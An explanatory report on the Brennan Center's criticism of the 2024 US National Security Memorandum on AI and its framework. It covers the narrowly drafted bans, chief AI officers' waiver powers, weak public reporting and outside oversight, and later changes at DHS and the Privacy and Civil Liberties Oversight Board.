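# The Brennan Center's Critique of the 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI

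## What did the 2024 memorandum and its framework require?

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25). The White House released it with the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which set detailed rules on how defence, intelligence and homeland security agencies may use AI. Faiza Patel and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that these rules had broad exemptions, gave the public little means of seeing how agencies applied them, and did too little for civil liberties. Patel first responded just after the release, in Just Security's collection of expert comments, *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*. Toh returned to the subject with a colleague, Emile Ayoub, in *The Business of Military AI* (March 2026), published about three months before President Donald Trump replaced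 the memorandum.

The Brennan Center is a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law that describes itself as part think tank and part advocacy group. Patel helps run its Liberty and National Security Program. In *AI Insight Forum* (2023), a statement to a group of senators, she said that the Center had worked for a decade on AI in intelligence, homeland security and law enforcement, and had found "scant publicly available evidence" that many of the tools work. Toh writes on government and military uses of AI. The Center had been pressing the White House over the memorandum's contents for months, so neither Patel nor Toh was a neutral reader of it.

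### Why national security had separate rules

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the administration's overall policy on AI. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed it with memo M-24-10, which requires federal agencies to follow minimum practices when they use AI that could affect people's safety or rights, but exempts "national security systems". Section 4.8 of the executive order also called for a separate memorandum, which the White House issued in 2024 as *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, formally NSM-25.

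While the OMB memo was still a draft, the Brennan Center argued in its comments to OMB against exempting intelligence agencies and national security systems wholesale from the minimum practices. On 28 March 2024, the day the final memo came out, the Brennan Center (2024) also objected that agencies could waive the practices or opt out of them without external review, although they had to report such decisions to OMB and generally disclose them. Toh explained in an interview with Federal News Network that each agency's chief AI officer, who oversees its AI use, could both grant waivers and judge whether an AI system was a principal basis for a decision, which helps determine whether the safeguards apply at all. The waiver and the "principal basis" test both reappear in the national security framework.

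Section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the US Code defines a national security system as a category of government information system that includes classified systems and systems for intelligence activities, military command and weapons. The framework adopts that definition by cross-reference. It applies when an agency uses AI as a component of a national security system, while the OMB memo or its successors cover every other federal use of AI. When AI is one feature of a larger computer system, the framework applies only to that feature.

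The category of national security AI includes many uses inside the United States. The framework binds the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security as well as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, and its list of sensitive uses includes asylum decisions and the labelling of individuals as suspected terrorists. Patel observed that domestic intelligence, law enforcement programmes and immigration matters are "very much part of the national security AI ecosystem". It is hard to say where the category ends. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked in Biden's science office, wrote in the Just Security round-up that national security and domestic uses have always blurred into each other, for example at the border.

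In July 2024, while the White House was still working on the memorandum, the Brennan Center (2024) and eleven other organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), sent it a joint letter, which EPIC (2024) announced on 23 July. Three individual experts also signed the letter. The signatories mainly asked the White House to take the OMB memo as the baseline and match its standards for assessment, testing, oversight and procurement. They wrote that the memorandum "should not create loopholes that give national security systems a pass." They wanted the two sets of rules to match because some AI systems, such as those used for monitoring at ports of entry, serve both ordinary enforcement and national security, and because agencies across the government license the same commercial products.

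In the rest of the letter, the signatories asked for a process for telling the public which systems the memorandum covers, regular reports to Congress, and some outside check so that no agency would be the sole judge of its own compliance. They wanted waivers to be time-limited and granted only where strictly necessary. They also listed uses they considered dangerous enough to ban or heavily restrict, including mass surveillance, target selection for military strikes, emotion recognition, predictive policing and social media monitoring.

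### A memorandum and a framework

NSM-25 runs to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and most of it is not about safeguards. In the Just Security round-up, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, divided it into three efforts: securing American leadership in AI through people, hardware and power; using AI across military and intelligence operations; and building international partnerships and norms. Section 4.2, the part relevant to the Brennan Center's critique, names the risks that agencies must manage and directs department heads to issue guidance to their own components. The twelve-page framework supplies the content of that guidance.

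The framework is also easier to change than the memorandum. The White House allowed officials to update it through a meeting of the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, an interagency body below cabinet level. Venkatasubramanian thought this was a good tactic, since the memorandum itself is hard to change and the rules need to keep up with the technology. However, officials could use the same procedure to tighten or loosen the rules. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, also noted that the framework was separate from the memorandum, and wanted officials to keep reassessing its categories so that they would not unduly limit national security uses. Nobody outside government can hold an agency to the framework in court, because a footnote disclaims any legally enforceable right.

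### The four pillars

**Pillar I** sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits nine of them. For example, agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. Much of the later argument concerns qualifying words in several of the nine bans.

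The framework also defines high-impact uses, which are not banned but require safeguards. The general definition covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, safety and several related interests. Agencies must also presume that a use is high-impact if AI controls or significantly influences the outcome of any of seven listed activities. These include tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action, and classifying a person as a terrorist or other security threat where that could affect the person's liberty, job or right to enter the country. The list also covers malicious software that can rewrite itself in dangerous ways without human oversight.

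Both the prohibited and high-impact categories cover immigration. An AI system may not decide an asylum claim by itself, but it may score, sort or recommend. If its output significantly influences the outcome, the agency must apply the high-impact safeguards. The rules for intelligence analysis are similar. An agency may use AI as the sole means of producing a finished report, which counts as a high-impact use, but if it circulates the report, it must warn readers that AI produced it.

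A separate Pentagon directive, number 3000.09, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. On Toh and Ayoub's reading, the framework seems to apply to AI that identifies targets, but the directive applies instead if the same system also strikes them. The framework does not cover certain activities, such as basic research and evaluating a product that an agency is only considering buying.

Each agency must review its existing and planned uses of AI against the framework's definitions to determine which are prohibited or high-impact. Department heads must add categories to either list as needed and publish an unclassified list of their additions, with classified annexes where necessary, but they cannot remove anything from the original lists. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, had urged the White House to require a joint review of high-impact operations led by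 the National Security Council, but the framework does not include one.

**Pillar II** sets out a dozen minimum practices that agencies had to begin following within 180 days, by 22 April 2025, three months into the next presidency. The agency first writes a risk and impact assessment that states what the AI is for, shows that it suits the task better than the alternatives, and documents how it might fail. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use the AI. The agency then tests the system in realistic conditions, and should not use it if it fails. An independent reviewer should also evaluate the system "to the extent practicable", but independent means only that the reviewer had no direct part in developing it, so the agency's own chief AI officer qualifies.

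The remaining practices require agencies to check whether a system performs markedly worse for some demographic groups, train operators on its limits, and guard against automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output uncritically. Agencies must also make specific people accountable for decisions that rely on AI, keep monitoring the system after deployment, and give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses.

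Federal employees and service members get additional protections. When AI influences hiring, promotion, dismissal or a medical finding about them, agencies must follow all the high-impact practices. Agencies must also notify the person if AI informed an adverse decision, as far as other law and policy allow, whereas travellers on a watchlist have no equivalent right to notice. Where practicable, employees and service members can also appeal to a human.

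A chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular application. The officer must first consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, and must find in writing that compliance would raise certain risks or obstruct critical operations. A waiver lasts up to a year and is renewable. The officer cannot delegate the decision, and must report it to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Waivers do not apply to prohibited uses, as the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* notes. An agency could pursue one of those uses only if the list of prohibitions changed.

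**Pillar III** covers record-keeping and monitoring. Each agency must compile an annual inventory of its high-impact AI uses, including those running under a waiver, and submit it to the national security adviser. The inventory must describe the purpose, benefits and risks of each use and how the agency manages those risks. Agencies also had 270 days to update their data policies, including what to do with a model after discovering that its training data was inaccurate or improperly obtained. Rules for such models matter in intelligence work because deleting a wrongly collected file does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

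The same pillar required every covered agency to have, within 60 days, a chief AI officer and an AI governance board of senior officials that included privacy and civil liberties staff. The chief AI officer had two duties that could conflict, removing barriers to the use of AI and overseeing compliance with the rules. In a later review essay, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), Patel called these officers "dual-hatted" and considered splitting the role, though she worried that a separate oversight post might be sidelined. Other officials, who reported directly to the agency head or the principal deputy, had to monitor privacy and civil liberties and write a report at least once a year.

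**Pillar IV**, on training and accountability, is the shortest and least prescriptive. Agencies must set training requirements for the people who build, operate, supervise and rely on AI. Their policies must identify who assesses risk at each stage, provide ways to hold developers and users responsible, and set procedures for investigating misuse. Agencies must also update their whistleblower protections so that staff can report concerns about AI to oversight officials. The framework leaves the details of these requirements, including any penalties, to each agency.

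### What Patel credited

In her statement for the Just Security round-up, Patel commended the administration for addressing national security AI, which other major initiatives, including the European Union's AI Act, had not done. She thought it notable that both the rules and national security adviser Jake Sullivan's remarks introducing them acknowledged the risks to civil rights and democratic values. She also pointed out that the rules cover domestic programmes. Facial recognition and social media monitoring, which OMB had already classed as affecting rights, count as high-impact when they occur in the United States, affect US persons or bear on immigration.

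Patel was more tentative about the safeguards themselves because she had not yet studied them in detail. They seemed to her broadly similar to OMB's, with one "welcome addition" requiring agencies to assess the quality of the data behind an AI system and whether the data fit the intended purpose. The text does require agencies to record how the data relate to the task, whether they cover the range of inputs the system will receive in real use, and how the agency will measure and limit errors. But this requirement applies only "to the extent practicable", and an agency that cannot see a vendor's training data may rely on the vendor's description.

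The coalition got much of what it wanted on testing and assessment, but less on the uses it had hoped to see banned or heavily restricted. The framework prohibits emotion recognition, with an exception for any "lawful and justified reason". It does not name target selection as either a prohibited or a high-impact use. It lists real-time biometric tracking and social media monitoring as high-impact uses, which an agency may pursue if it follows the minimum practices or if its chief AI officer waives them.

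## Why did the Brennan Center say the exemptions were too broad?

The nine bans are the strictest part of the framework, because no official can waive them. Patel thought they mattered less than they seemed to. In her statement for the Just Security round-up, she described most of them as "very narrowly scoped", citing the ban on using AI to profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights. An agency can usually name another reason for watching an activist, so the activist's speech is no longer the sole basis. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU made the same point in the round-up, writing that intelligence officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI had long got round similar limits by citing an additional purpose, "however vague or unfounded".

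The text supports this. The drafters had a reason to include some qualifier, since lawful speech can be evidence of a plot, and a ban on ever considering it would hamper ordinary investigations. But "solely" is about the narrowest word they could have chosen. They could instead have banned targeting whenever protected activity was the main reason for it, or a substantial one.

### The limits inside the bans

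Each of the other eight bans also has limiting words, though some matter far more than others.

| Banned use of AI | Limiting words | What an agency may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling, targeting or tracking people for exercising their rights | "based solely on" | Track them if it has any further reason |
| Suppressing or burdening free speech or the right to a lawyer | "unlawfully" | Burden speech in ways that existing law allows |
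| Disadvantaging people by race, sex, religion and similar traits | "unlawfully" | Treat groups differently where existing law allows |
| Inferring a person's emotional state | "except for a lawful and justified reason" | Infer it for any reason the agency can justify |
| Inferring religion, race, sexual orientation or politics | "relying solely on biometrics data" | Infer them from biometrics combined with other data |
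| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | Applies only without rigorous testing and trained oversight | Use AI estimates once both are in place |
| Deciding a person's immigration status | "final determination" | Use AI to score or recommend |
| Circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI | "without sufficient warnings" | Circulate it with a warning |
| Removing the human from nuclear decisions | Covers actions "critical to" the president's decision | Automate steps that are not critical |

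The nuclear ban is the firmest of the nine prohibitions. The rules on casualty estimates and intelligence reports are closer to conditions of use than to bans. The two bans on acting "unlawfully" add little because existing law already forbids that conduct.

The White House also limited every prohibition on the list to using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the prohibited thing. If a watchlisting tool wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others and nobody meant it to, the ban on discrimination probably does not apply. The agency would instead have to address the problem under the minimum practices, which include a check for unequal performance that a chief AI officer can waive.

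The framework also has a general rule that Patel's statement did not discuss. Agencies may not use AI in ways that violate domestic or international law or pose "unacceptable levels of risk". This rule does not depend on intent, so it could cover harms that the nine bans miss. But the framework does not define unacceptable risk or name anyone to judge it, so the rule's effect would have depended on how willing each agency was to apply it to itself.

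The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab asked ten experts to annotate the memorandum. Its summary, *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), records a similar concern that some of the bans are narrowly drafted. Patel and Toomey were two of the ten, so this support is only partly independent.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian gave the administration more credit. He was encouraged that the framework had a list of prohibited uses and that emotion detection was on it, even with the exception for "lawful and justified" reasons. He thought the documents went "a lot further" in protecting people than anything strictly required. He had co-written the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which made an exception for national security, so he was comparing the framework with a record of no limits, while Patel was comparing it with the rules for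 civilian agencies. Venkatasubramanian also wrote that time would tell whether the framework's exceptions were real edge cases or enormous holes.

Brandon Pugh of R Street worried, by contrast, that the framework's categories might prove too restrictive, because the technology was changing quickly and nobody could yet see all its advantages. R Street's *Implications of Biden’s national security memorandum for artificial intelligence*, published on the day of the release, added that adversaries would not respect such limits. Neither piece names a useful application that a ban would have stopped, and the table suggests why an example would be hard to find. If the bans are as narrow as Patel said, they restrict agencies very little. Pugh's concern is more plausible for the minimum practices, which take time and staff. Since department heads could not shorten the high-impact list, an agency that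 found a safeguard unworkable had to seek a waiver.

### Who can waive the safeguards, and why

The waiver power worried the Brennan Center long before the framework existed. In 2023 it had urged OMB to tighten the standards for waivers and to oversee them, according to the Brennan Center's *Comments Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget on Draft Guidance*. When the final OMB memo came out, Patel said that agencies should escape the minimum practices only in "truly exceptional" cases. The framework gave national security agencies a similar power. To use it, a chief AI officer must find in writing, after a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that following a practice would do one of these things:

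- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations
- create exceptionally grave damage to national security.

The Brennan Center had already criticised the first ground when it appeared in the OMB memo, arguing that practices meant to reduce risks could hardly increase them. That is mostly right, but to check whether a system works equally well for different religious groups, for instance, an agency may have to collect data on people's religion, which creates a privacy risk.

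The national security ground sets a high standard, "exceptionally grave damage", which is also the phrase US classification rules use to define top secret information. But an officer doesn't have to meet it, because any one ground is enough, and an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" is much easier to show. The framework defines neither "unacceptable" nor "critical". An officer could treat a delay for testing as an impediment, and most safeguards cause some delay.

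DHS under Biden gave some indication of how an agency might interpret such a power. According to Axios (2025), the department said that chief AI officers could waive civil rights and privacy risk assessments when these impeded law enforcement and national security operations. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, had pressed Biden to close that loophole because it could lead to misuse in immigration enforcement. The Axios account does not include the words "unacceptable" or "critical", though the reporter may have shortened the wording. It also does not show how often, if at all, officers granted such waivers.

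The framework puts no limit on how often an officer can renew a one-year waiver. A waiver can cover "one or more" of the practices, so an officer could in principle waive all of them for a system. The officer must keep a central record of waivers, review each one every year and reassess it if the circumstances change significantly. However, the same officer grants, reviews and renews the waiver. The department head and the national security adviser receive the justification and evidence, but neither has to approve the waiver. The duty to consult is also weak, because the officer can consult other officials instead of the civil liberties and privacy officers.

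These rules are still stricter than a blanket exemption. In its July 2024 letter, the coalition had asked for waivers to be time-limited and strictly necessary, and the framework does limit how long they last. The framework is also somewhat stricter than the memorandum, which referred only to balancing safeguards against the need to use AI for "critical agency missions and operations". Brianna Rosen concluded from the memorandum's wording that the executive branch "is not tying its hands".

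The joint review that Ashley Deeks had proposed, led by the National Security Council, would have been a stronger check. She modelled it on the processes that reportedly exist for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations, and wanted waivers to be hard for agencies to get. She reasoned that officials who work in secret should have to justify their decisions to people "somewhat removed from the fray". Joint review would be hard to apply to every high-impact use, though. The high-impact category includes tools that sort asylum claims and match faces, which agencies may use thousands of times a day. A White House committee could review an agency's decision to adopt such a tool, but not each use of it.

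An agency can also avoid the safeguards without a waiver by concluding that a use is not high-impact. The framework's general definition covers AI that is a "principal basis" for a risky decision. The Brennan Center had compared the same test in the OMB memo with a New York City law that requires employers to audit hiring software for bias, but only if the software "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human judgement. Few employers have posted audits under that law. The comparison applies less to the framework's list of specific activities, where the AI need only "significantly influence" the outcome. Even for those activities, the framework only presumes that the use is high-impact, and it does not explain how an agency could rebut the presumption.

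The text supports Patel's claim that agencies could waive the safeguards on their own authority. How often they would have done so depended on the agencies, since a strict chief AI officer could have refused nearly all waiver requests under the same wording.

### Two sets of rules

These provisions apply only once someone decides that a system falls under the framework. On paper, the framework and the OMB memo leave no gap between them, but Patel objected that outsiders did not know which programmes came under which rules and so could not assess whether the safeguards were adequate.

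She was right about the text. The framework adds nothing to the legal definition of a national security system. It does not list the systems it covers, name an official to settle doubtful cases, or create the process the coalition had requested for informing the public. The legal definition depends largely on a system's purpose, so two offices in the same department could use the same commercial product under different rules. The experts who annotated the memorandum for DFRLab also thought the term "national security systems" was too broad and expected agencies to apply it inconsistently. R Street pointed out that the memorandum also has a classified version, so outsiders cannot rule out further instructions on coverage.

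The two sets of safeguards are similar, but the OMB memo generally requires agencies to disclose their waivers to the public. Under the framework, agencies must publish the number of waivers. The annual reports of their civil liberties and privacy officers cover the scope, justification and evidence only as far as the protection of sources and methods allows. An agency that preferred less attention could therefore have had a reason to call a borderline system a national security system. Patel and Toomey had warned against two-tier rules in December 2023 in *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, published by Just Security. Patel's 2024 statement did not show that any agency had chosen its label for this reason, but it came a day or so after the release, when such evidence was unlikely to exist yet.

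### A hypothetical case: monitoring a protest organiser

Suppose an analyst in DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis starts using a commercial AI tool in May 2025, just after the deadline for adopting the minimum practices. The analyst uses it to follow a US citizen who organises marches against deportations in Portland, Oregon. The tool collects and summarises her public posts and gives her a score for the risk of violence.

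The case is invented, but the office has done similar things. In July 2020, during the protests in Portland after George Floyd's murder, it sent law enforcement agencies intelligence reports summarising the tweets of two journalists who had published leaked DHS documents. After *The Washington Post* revealed this, the acting secretary of homeland security, Chad Wolf, ordered the office to stop collecting information on journalists. DHS lawyers later reviewed the office's work in Portland and described dossiers it had compiled on people arrested around the protests. In her statement, Patel listed the reports on journalists among the abuses that DHS's internal watchdogs had failed to curb. She had also told senators in 2023 that the department's social media monitoring often targets protected speech and political movements.

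The framework probably governs the analyst's tool, because the office is part of the intelligence community and uses the tool for intelligence work. If the DHS police who guard federal buildings used the same tool to prepare for the same march, the OMB memo would probably apply instead. The organiser would have little chance of finding out which rules protected her.

The framework bans the monitoring, with no waiver available, if the analyst's only reason is that the woman organises protests. But suppose somebody broke the windows of a federal courthouse at an earlier march. The analyst can then record an interest in threats to federal property, and the organiser's speech is no longer the sole basis for watching her. The office's 2017 guidelines already barred it from gathering intelligence for the sole purpose of monitoring protected speech, but they did not prevent the reports on journalists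 in 2020. That summer the office also told its staff that they could collect intelligence on threats to monuments and statues, which gave them another reason to look at protests.

Two other bans come close to applying. If the tool bases its score partly on how angry the posts sound, it is arguably inferring a person's emotional state from data about them, but the office could answer that preventing violence is a "lawful and justified reason". The ban on burdening free speech applies only to unlawful burdens, and officials may generally read public posts.

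The monitoring is probably a high-impact use. The framework presumes that activities on OMB's list of rights-affecting uses are high-impact if they occur in the United States or affect US persons, and Patel read this as covering social media monitoring. The office could dispute that reading, since OMB's list mentions social media monitoring in the context of law enforcement and the office does intelligence work. It could also argue that the tool only gathers posts and the analyst draws the conclusions, though the violence score makes that hard to believe. A separate item on the framework's list applies if the score leads the office to classify the organiser as a national security threat in a way that could affect her liberty or other constitutional rights.

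Once the office accepts that the use is high-impact, it has to show that the tool suits the task better than the alternatives and test it in realistic conditions. That would have been a real change for DHS. Patel and Toomey wrote in Just Security that in 2017 the department's inspector general criticised five social media monitoring pilots for not measuring whether they worked. Other internal reviews found that such programmes had questionable value or "no value". But testing mainly protects people from tools that work poorly. A tool that accurately followed a peaceful organiser could pass, and the main remaining obstacle would be the office's own judgement of whether the benefits outweighed the risk to her civil liberties.

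Suppose the next march is on Saturday and the tests would take two months. The chief AI officer could waive the tests by finding that waiting would be an unacceptable impediment to protecting the courthouse. A careful officer might refuse, because analysts can read public posts without AI. The wording allows either decision. A one-year waiver would let the office keep using the untested tool long after Saturday, unless the officer revoked the waiver or decided that circumstances had changed enough to reassess it.

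## Why did it find transparency and oversight too weak?

The organiser in Portland would probably never hear about the waiver. The public is sure to see only a yearly count that includes her case. Patel, in her statement for the Just Security round-up, regretted that the good work the documents required would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors".

### What agencies had to publish

The White House framework made agencies keep a good many records, but most of them went only to other officials.

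| Record | Required recipients inside government | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Number of waivers | None specified | A yearly total, and how many are active |
| Scope, reasons and evidence for each waiver | Department head and national security adviser | Whatever the protection of sources and methods allows |
| Inventory of high-impact uses | National security adviser | Nothing required |
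| Oversight officials' yearly report | Agency head, at a minimum | Whatever classification and other laws allow |
| Uses that a department adds to the banned or high-impact lists | National security adviser | An unclassified list, possibly with a secret annex |

The waiver count is the firmest promise in the table, but readers could learn little from it. The wording seems to allow the Director of National Intelligence to publish one figure for all the intelligence agencies together. If that figure were 40, outsiders could not tell without the inventory whether the waivers came from 50 high-impact uses or 5,000. A waiver of one training requirement would also count the same as a waiver of every safeguard.

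Privacy and civil liberties officers had to describe every waiver in the regular reports they already file under a 2007 law. Patel called this provision "potentially important" but said she would wait to see how much it achieved. In her experience, such reports were often "sanitized", perhaps because agency leaders vetted them first. She also feared that agencies would interpret the exception for sources and methods (the people and techniques that supply intelligence) too broadly.

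Her fear is reasonable, since the officers work for the agencies whose waivers they describe. The ACLU and the Brennan Center had made a related complaint to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in July 2024. They wrote in *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024) that the privacy documents DHS and the FBI must publish often come late, leave out critical information or never appear.

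The inventory was still an improvement. Patel told senators in 2023 that a 2022 law on government AI exempts the intelligence agencies from all its requirements and excuses the Pentagon from compiling an inventory. The framework required them to compile one. But in her 2025 review of Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box*, Patel noted that there was no provision for making the inventory public, although DHS and the FBI already published similar information about some of their other AI systems.

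### Overseers inside the agencies

The framework relies on officials in each agency to catch misuse. Brianna Rosen thought it would be a problem for the intelligence agencies to run the waiver process while also "grading [their] own homework".

Patel's main example was DHS's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and its Privacy Office. She wrote that weak legal authority and a lack of support from leaders had kept these offices from stopping racial and religious profiling or the surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs. In 2023 she told senators that DHS's civil rights, legal and privacy staff could review the documents for new AI analysis tools, but that others in the department had traditionally "easily overruled" them on operational grounds.

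That judgement comes from a long-standing critic, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found something similar. It reported that DHS had no procedures for assessing bias across all its detection and monitoring technology. According to Biometric Update's *DHS needs to better assess bias, privacy impact of AI surveillance*, GAO also found that the department's law enforcement agencies "may seek out advice" on bias from the civil rights office. The office can do little to stop a programme if it advises only when asked.

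DHS's internal reviewers sometimes found problems. The department's lawyers documented what went wrong in Portland, but they completed their review in 2021, after the intelligence office had already circulated its reports on the protests. In 2022, the inspector general found that the office still lacked comprehensive policies for collecting open-source information. The framework directs department heads to give overseers enough money, training and information. Patel wanted more specific measures, such as assigning some of the agencies' new AI specialists to oversight.

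The FBI's facial recognition system shows how an agency's testing can leave out an important kind of error. GAO's 2016 report, as Patel described it to senators, used two measures of accuracy: the detection rate, which is how often the system finds a person who is in its database, and the false positive rate, which is how often it wrongly matches someone. The FBI had tested only the detection rate, and only in one scenario. It reasoned that the system could not produce a false positive because it produced leads, not identifications. GAO replied that this "presents an incomplete view of the system's accuracy".

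The FBI's reasoning has some merit, since the system returns up to 50 possible matches and nobody expects all of them to be the suspect. But if the suspect isn't in the database, every match is someone else, and agents may start investigating one of those people. Without a false positive rate, the FBI couldn't say how often that happened. GAO later found in 2021 that the FBI had not tracked which outside facial recognition systems its staff used, and in 2023 that almost none of the agents using a tool from the company Clearview AI had training in it.

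The framework would have required the training and realistic testing, but it does not say which error rates an agency must measure, so the FBI might have argued that its old test was enough. The independent reviewer could have been another FBI official, though an auditor outside the FBI had to point out the gap.

### The missing outside check

Patel called external oversight "conspicuously absent" from the memorandum and the framework. In April 2024, she and Patrick Toomey had suggested PCLOB as a model for it in Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. PCLOB is a five-member board that reviews counterterrorism programmes and weighs the need for them against privacy and civil liberties.

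The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board appealed to Patel and Toomey because it is independent of the agencies but has access to classified documents and agency staff. It can ask the Attorney General to subpoena people outside government, which would matter for AI that private companies build. It must publish its reports as far as classification allows. Patel and Toomey credited it with explaining to the public how the National Security Agency collected Americans' call records in bulk, and how the government searches for Americans' messages in data gathered without a warrant. The board cannot order an agency to stop anything, though it has recommended that agencies end programmes.

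Patel and Toomey acknowledged the limits of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). Its mandate covers counterterrorism, so it could miss cases such as that of the Portland organiser, or the surveillance of racial justice protesters that officials justified as protecting federal monuments. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one of them identified as a technologist, and a yearly budget of $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the DHS inspector general. Since its creation it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups. Vacancies had often left it unable to operate, and only the chair worked full time. For these reasons, Patel and Toomey wanted Congress to widen PCLOB's mandate or create a new body.

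Toomey complained in the round-up that neither the memorandum nor the framework mentions the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That is true, but the board kept its existing powers, as did the Government Accountability Office and the inspectors general. The framework failed, however, to give any of them a new role or to tell agencies to send them the AI inventory.

The memorandum gave Congress no new role either. Deeks, who uses the term "double black box" for hard-to-inspect AI used inside secret operations, noted that the memorandum required several reports to the president or the national security adviser but none to Congress. She urged Congress to find out how agencies were applying it, and thought close allies should do the same.

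Patel's point holds for the memorandum, but the framework partly addresses it. A 2007 law requires civil liberties officers to send their reports to congressional committees and PCLOB as well as to the agency head. Since those reports had to cover every waiver, some information would have reached Congress, subject to the limits that worried Patel, but the inventory would not have gone to Congress automatically.

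Reporting to Congress would not have been a simple fix. When Patel reviewed Deeks's book, she asked whether members and their staff had the expertise to evaluate what they received. She also pointed out that existing models, such as the rules for reporting covert operations, depend on having separate actions to report. An AI system that supports commanders in battle may run continuously, so Congress would first have to decide which of its outputs or failures were worth reporting.

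The OMB memo requires agencies to notify people of some AI-informed decisions and let them challenge the result. The national security memorandum has no such rule, which Toomey called a "huge hole". He accepted that security might require changes to the timing and content of a notice, but he did not accept dropping the requirement altogether.

Under the framework, agencies should consider having their oversight officials make sure that the agency can investigate and remedy complaints, including anonymous ones. But people rarely complain about a system they don't know exists. Americans on the No Fly List can learn that they are on it, though the government may withhold the reasons. The ACLU and the Brennan Center noted that travellers on other watchlists can't even get confirmation that they are listed. The drafters did write a stronger rule for federal employees.

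### The case for secrecy and internal review

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this from the public. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created, argued that the ability of agencies to develop and use AI for national security "must be preserved". Publishing too much could damage that ability. If DHS disclosed which travel patterns a screening tool looks for, smugglers could avoid them. If an agency announced that it had waived testing for a cyber defence system, a foreign intelligence service would know which system to probe.

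Reviewers inside an agency hold the necessary clearances and understand the mission. They can also object before a system goes into use, whereas an outside board may take years to publish a report. Deeks allowed that the new AI governance boards and a group that coordinates the chief AI officers might be enough to make officials justify their decisions to each other.

In Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, Patel and Toomey accepted that some aspects of these systems might have to "remain under wraps", but they complained that the administration leaned much too far towards secrecy. The examples above partly support them, because a smuggler would benefit from seeing the list of travel patterns, not from learning that DHS screens travellers with AI.

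Patel's 2025 review offers a precedent in Congress's requirement that the government consider declassifying important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves and supervises some intelligence surveillance. Parts of the published opinions are usually blacked out, but people outside government have still been able to judge whether some programmes were legal. PCLOB's members can read classified files, so the need to keep secrets from the public is no argument against the board. A better argument is that an outside board may be too slow and too small, but Patel and Toomey thought Congress could fix this with money and full-time members.

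### What happened after 2024

In January 2025 President Trump removed PCLOB's three Democrats, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member of a board that needs three for a quorum. The board could no longer publish reports such as its study of facial recognition in aviation, according to an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*.

That turned out to be too pessimistic. In July 2025 Patel cited a recent PCLOB report on the Transportation Security Administration's use of facial recognition. Williams explained in 2025 that the board's policy allowed staff to continue their work and publish it without a quorum, as long as one member remained. The board had voted to open the projects she described before it lost its quorum.

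These events confirm that national security AI lacked a secure outside check, but they also expose a weakness in the model that Patel and Toomey had recommended. Their article discussed the problems of vacancies and part-time members, but not the risk that a president would dismiss members. A new AI board built on the same model would have faced that risk unless Congress found a way to protect its members.

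In March 2025, DHS also announced deep staff cuts at its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, though it later said the office would continue to perform its legally required duties. That July, Patel described "sweeping" cuts to oversight staff and budgets across the administration. The framework had directed department heads to fund their overseers adequately, but nobody outside the executive branch could enforce this.

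DHS has also given its chief AI officer more power. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Wilkinson (2026) reported in October that the officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans. The 2024 framework did not allow bans to be waived.

Patel's prediction about sanitized reports is harder to check. The memorandum was replaced little more than a year after the deadline for the safeguards, which left time for perhaps one round of annual figures. It is unclear whether any agency published its waiver total. In a July 2025 review, Patel urged agencies to release as much as possible in their oversight reports but cited no published example, though the deadline had passed only three months earlier.

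DHS's public AI inventory indirectly shows how a department with many security functions behaves when it has to disclose its AI use. It cannot show how agencies behaved under the framework, because it falls under the civilian rules. The Trump administration rewrote those rules in 2025 but kept the requirement to publish.

In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in October that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Rachel Levinson-Waldman has long written for the Brennan Center, so the assessment is not neutral. GAO had reached a milder conclusion in February, finding that DHS's AI inventory contained the required information. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions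 Remain* (2026), the two assessments addressed different questions. GAO checked whether the required information was there, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether the public could use it to judge a system's risks.

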